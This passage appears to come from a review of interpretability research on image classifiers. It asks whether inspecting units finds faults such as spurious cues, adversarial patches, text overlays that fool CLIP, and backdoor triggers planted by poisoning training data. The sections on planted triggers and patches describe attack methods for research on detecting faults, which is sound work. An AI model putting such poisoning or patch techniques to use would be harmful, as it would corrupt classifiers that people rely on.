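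*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that the behaviour of a language model for programming settled while the neurons responsible for it kept changing, though ever more slowly. It also describes a measurement error that could affect studies of image classifiers. Researchers may measure change by comparing each checkpoint with a later one, usually 10,000 steps away. Near the end of training, the latest available checkpoint may be only 2,000 steps away, so they find less change even if the units are changing as fast as before. In the language model, this error made neurons for twelve programming constructs appear to settle just before training ended. To find out what slows the change, the paper proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

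### What a single final checkpoint cannot show

Most studies of units examine only the finished network. Its weights don't show when in training a unit began to respond to dogs' faces, or whether it would still respond to them after ten more epochs. They also don't show whether a selective unit that no longer affects the output helped the network learn earlier in training.

Activations do not show which training pictures produced a unit's response. In *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, Pfahler and Morik (2022) argue that people should ask why a network learned to compute an output, as well as how it does so. Their method saves every weight update. A layer's weights are their starting values plus all the updates, so its weighted sums for a new picture can be split into contributions from those values and from each update.

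Suppose a weight started at a random value of 0.5, and training then added 1 from pictures of cats and 0.5 from pictures of dogs, bringing it to 2. If the weight multiplies an activation of 3, the result is 6, of which 3 comes from the cat pictures, 1.5 from the dog pictures and 1.5 from the random start. Someone who had only the final weight couldn't recover this division, because many other training histories also end at 2.

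A normal training batch mixes classes, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Pfahler and Morik therefore trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with batches whose loss came from a single class. For one picture that the network classified as a frog, training pictures of frogs had the greatest influence on the activations in layer 14. The influences of the classes generally differed clearly in the later layers and much less in the earlier ones. The unusual batches probably lowered accuracy somewhat, since the network reached only 82 per cent.

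A unit's change in activation during training can be divided among the pictures that produced the updates, but this division describes only the run that took place. It doesn't show what would have happened with different data. If a network trained on cat and dog pictures had never seen the cats, it would have made different mistakes on the dogs, so the updates from the dog pictures would have been different. Finding out whether a unit depends on certain pictures requires retraining the network without them.

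## Whether inspecting units helps find a classifier's faults

A classifier can do well on its test photographs by relying on something irrelevant. If nearly every training photograph of a duck shows water, the network can learn to recognise ducks partly by the water. Its accuracy will stay high as long as the test photographs of ducks show water too. Researchers hope to find such faults by inspecting units, before the faults cause errors on new photographs, such as one of a duck on grass. They have found several, but mostly in examples they chose themselves. When experimenters planted a fault and tested whether people could identify it, people missed it more than half the time.

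### Predicting which object will change the answer

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used atlases of Inception-V1 to predict errors and then confirm them:

1. For each cell of the atlas, estimate how much its average activations raise each class's logit, by multiplying activations by gradients.
2. Compare two similar classes, and look for a cell that supports one more than the other but resembles something unrelated.
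3. Paste a photograph of the unrelated thing onto pictures of the other class and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers comparing grey whales with great white sharks found that one cell supporting "shark" seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. So they added a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They also found that the network recognised scuba divers partly with activations that support "steam locomotive", apparently because air tanks look like parts of a locomotive.

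They then tried ten such patches, including the ones they had already shown to work, on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the predicted error in about two in five photographs, or half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also pasted in random noise to check that the patches didn't work merely by covering the animal. Noise is a weak control because it contains no object. Pasting in objects that the atlas did not single out would have tested the prediction better.

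The two-in-five success rate also covers only chosen patches, so it doesn't measure how often the method works. Carter and colleagues say that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch, and that they tested only one network. Patches that a program optimises to cause an error do so far more reliably. The atlas contributed the idea of trying a baseball.

An atlas shows combinations of units, but labels for single units have led to similar predictions. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists the Compositional Explanations work among studies that found combinations of features that fool a network.

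### Written words in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of several versions of CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the closest caption. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". They sampled 50 units and judged 76 per cent interpretable and another 18 per cent polysemantic but with recognisable parts.

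If a unit responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else might mislead the classifier. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a prediction that depends more closely on one unit. Dollar signs activate a unit associated with finance, and adding several to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

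It isn't clear whether inspecting units exposed CLIP's weakness to written words. According to the credits in Goh and colleagues' paper, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read, and he proposed these attacks after the discovery that it used text to classify images. The credits don't say how that discovery was made. Someone who knew that CLIP could read might have tried putting a label on an apple without inspecting any units. The dollar signs are better evidence for inspection, but they are one example, and the researchers could choose which examples to publish.

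### Background cues in ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for irrelevant cues more systematically. They used the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images, because the units in such networks tend to be easier for people to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they ranked the units by their average contribution to the class's logit (mean activation times weight) and took the top five, giving 1,160 unit-class pairs. Five online workers viewed each pair through the five photographs of the class that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the photographs altered to raise the activation. They then said whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background.

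The majority chose a separate object or the background for 160 of the pairs, across 93 of the classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they did so for all five units. These figures don't apply to ImageNet as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included the classes that are easiest and hardest for networks to classify.

The workers had judged each unit from only five photographs, so Singla and Feizi checked whether the answers held for photographs that activated the unit less strongly. For each pair of class and unit, they took the 65 training photographs from the class that most activated the unit, and asked other workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 pairs, most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets.

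The next step was to find out whether an ordinary classifier relies on these cues. The researchers used each heatmap as a mask m and added random noise z only where the unit had been active:

x + σ(z × m).

A person can still see what a picture shows after noise with σ = 0.25 is added. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4 per cent of the original photographs of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Adding noise to any of the irrelevant cues, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to parts of the bird lowered accuracy by at most 4.6. This difference could not be seen from accuracy on the original photographs. Equalising the amount of noise produced similar results for the classes examined.

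The test doesn't quite show that the network would fail on a drake standing on a lawn, because noise on the water may have added misleading evidence as well as removing useful evidence. Only testing the network on photographs of drakes on land would show whether it fails there. The units belonged to a different network from the one with the fault, an ordinary ResNet-50. They were used to find and outline cues in the photographs, so the result doesn't depend on the ResNet-50 having a unit for water.

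A simpler approach is to look at the photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Singla and Feizi object that this misses cues that help the classifier get photographs right. If every drake in the collection is on water, relying on the water causes no errors, so the errors cannot reveal it. But if a few drakes are on land, the errors may well include them, and somebody could notice the missing water without inspecting any units. Inspecting units therefore helps most when the dataset has no exceptions to such a pattern. Singla and Feizi did not measure how many of their 160 cues people could have found from errors alone.

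### Planted triggers

To measure how often a method finds a fault, researchers need to know what the fault is. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet50 by altering a small share of its training photographs. Each fault links a trigger to an unrelated class. Four triggers are small patches, such as a smiley face that causes the network to classify a photograph as a bullfrog. Four are styles applied to the whole photograph, such as a jellybean texture. The other four are ordinary objects, such as a fork, which may cause a photograph to be classified as a cicada. The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100 per cent of test pictures, and the objects on 31 to 43 per cent. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

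The researchers applied nine methods that generate or select pictures to reveal what makes the network more likely to predict a class. For each trigger, 100 people saw the ten best pictures from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. With the best single method, people identified the trigger 49 per cent of the time, averaged over the 12 triggers. Combining all nine seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers.

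Pictures of inner units did worse than pictures of the planted class's output unit. To choose the inner units, the researchers doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer on ordinary photographs, and kept the ten that raised the planted class's logit most. They suggest that a trigger usually activates several units together, and that many of the ten units responded to things unrelated to it. The way the units were chosen may also have contributed. Doubling an activation of zero has no effect, so a unit that responds only to the smiley face would never be chosen if no photograph contains one. Choosing units by their weights on the planted class would have avoided this.

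In some ways the task was easier than real debugging. The methods started from the planted class, and the answer was one of eight options. An engineer would have 1,000 classes to suspect and no list of possible answers. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

The nine methods did not include looking at misclassified photographs. Doing so couldn't reveal a patch or a style that no photograph contains, but it might reveal the objects. The researchers relabelled about one training photograph in 1,500 for each object. If forks are equally common among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 photographs contain a fork, and the network would classify about ten of those as cicadas. Anyone who looked through the photographs misclassified as cicadas would have a fair chance of noticing the forks.

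Casper's group also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that matter to a decision. Even when the pictures contained the trigger, most of the tools struggled to locate it better than a program that marks edges.

In the 2024 competition, entrants tried to beat the 49 per cent record and to identify four more object triggers that the organisers had kept secret. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record, with a generator trained to make patches that cause the planted error. The results for the secret triggers were better still, although here the researchers made the guesses themselves:

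| Entry | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues (trained patch generator) | 4 of 4 |
| Nicolson (directions derived from words) | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues (optimised patch, refined by a diffusion model) | 3 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow (activation maximisation of the logit) | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen (search for natural patches) | 1 of 4 |

Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the network's activations, so it needs no pictures. It then measures how quickly the class's logit rises along that direction. Repeating this for a long list of words gives a ranking, but most of the top words just describe the class. Nicolson therefore kept only the words to which the altered network was much more sensitive than a clean one. Yun's team also compared the two networks, so both entries with full marks used a clean network, which an engineer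 who suspects a fault in the only available classifier doesn't have.

In their entry, Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising a class's logit tends to produce the class's ordinary features and hide the trigger. Changing what they maximised only partly solved this. According to Casper and colleagues, methods have now helped people find all the patch and object triggers in the original benchmark, but the style triggers remain undetected.

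### Cues that the user does not suspect

Participants in these tests knew there was something to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when users don't. They trained some networks on pictures in which one class always carried an irrelevant cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). Adding the cue to a picture of another class made these networks switch their prediction to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time. They compared these networks with others that ignored the cues.

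The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. They warned only some of them about possible irrelevant cues. Some participants saw only the network's answers, while the rest also saw one of three explanations. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that most affect the class. TCAV uses a direction in the network's activations to measure the effect of a concept supplied by the user. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on an answer. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

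| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues are a little too harsh in concluding that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. Even without one, SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the median rating for the faulty network from 4 to 3 and left the sound network's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so people became less sure of the faulty network without rejecting it. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV rated it below 3.

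False alarms were also a problem. On dog photographs with a tag, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a measure on which 1 means identical. Heatmaps from the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it, so a user who saw the tag highlighted could not tell whether the network relied on it.

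The study did not include pictures of units. TCAV comes closest, because its directions are combinations of units, but it can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. Exemplars and synthetic pictures don't require anyone to think of the concepts first, which is an advantage in principle. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism and argues that some explanations may reveal cues that the user doesn't suspect.

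### Describing a classifier's biases in words

Newer systems try to interpret the pictures for the user. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the text prompt of an image generator until its pictures strongly activate a chosen class or unit. To report on a class, it makes 50 such pictures, a language model captions them, and a second copy of the model summarises the captions as a description of the classifier's biases. The system needs the classifier but none of its training photographs.

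The researchers tested the reports on two classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on balanced data, and the second on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. Raters gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and clarity, but they had been told about the biases beforehand. The ratings therefore show that the reports convinced people who already knew about the biases, but don't show whether the reports would have alerted someone who didn't.

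A better check was to add the most prominent cue from each report to the image generator's prompt. The new pictures activated the classifier more strongly, so the language model had not simply invented the cues. The pictures still come from a generator with its own biases, an objection Fel and colleagues raised to earlier methods of this kind.

Carnemolla and colleagues also used DEXTER to help correct two classifiers. One identifies blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. The other separates waterbirds from landbirds in the Waterbirds collection, where some waterbirds appear on land. The researchers used DEXTER to find words associated with each class, and CLIP to sort the photographs into groups using those words. They then retrained each classifier with a procedure that focuses on the group with the worst results. B2T, the closest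 competing method, takes its words from captions of misclassified photographs.

| How the groups were found | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups, ordinary training | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Correct groups supplied | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |
| B2T (misclassified photographs) | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
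| DEXTER (synthetic pictures) | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

B2T, which looks at misclassified photographs, worked about as well as DEXTER, which probes the network. DEXTER can find its words without photographs, but the retraining needs them, so anyone able to retrain the classifier could probably have used B2T. Both methods did about as well as supplying the correct groups, which suggests that the retraining procedure accounts for most of the improvement once the groups are roughly right. Retraining also lowered average accuracy. With DEXTER, the drop was about 3 percentage points on CelebA and 5 on Waterbirds.

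Finding a fault does not guarantee that it can be corrected. Carter and colleagues showed that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale can make a classifier label it a shark, but they offered no way to prevent this. Singla and Feizi suggested that their outlines of relevant and irrelevant regions could guide training, but did not test this. Flovik removed a network's ability to recognise churches by editing its final layer, without retraining, but that ability was not a fault.
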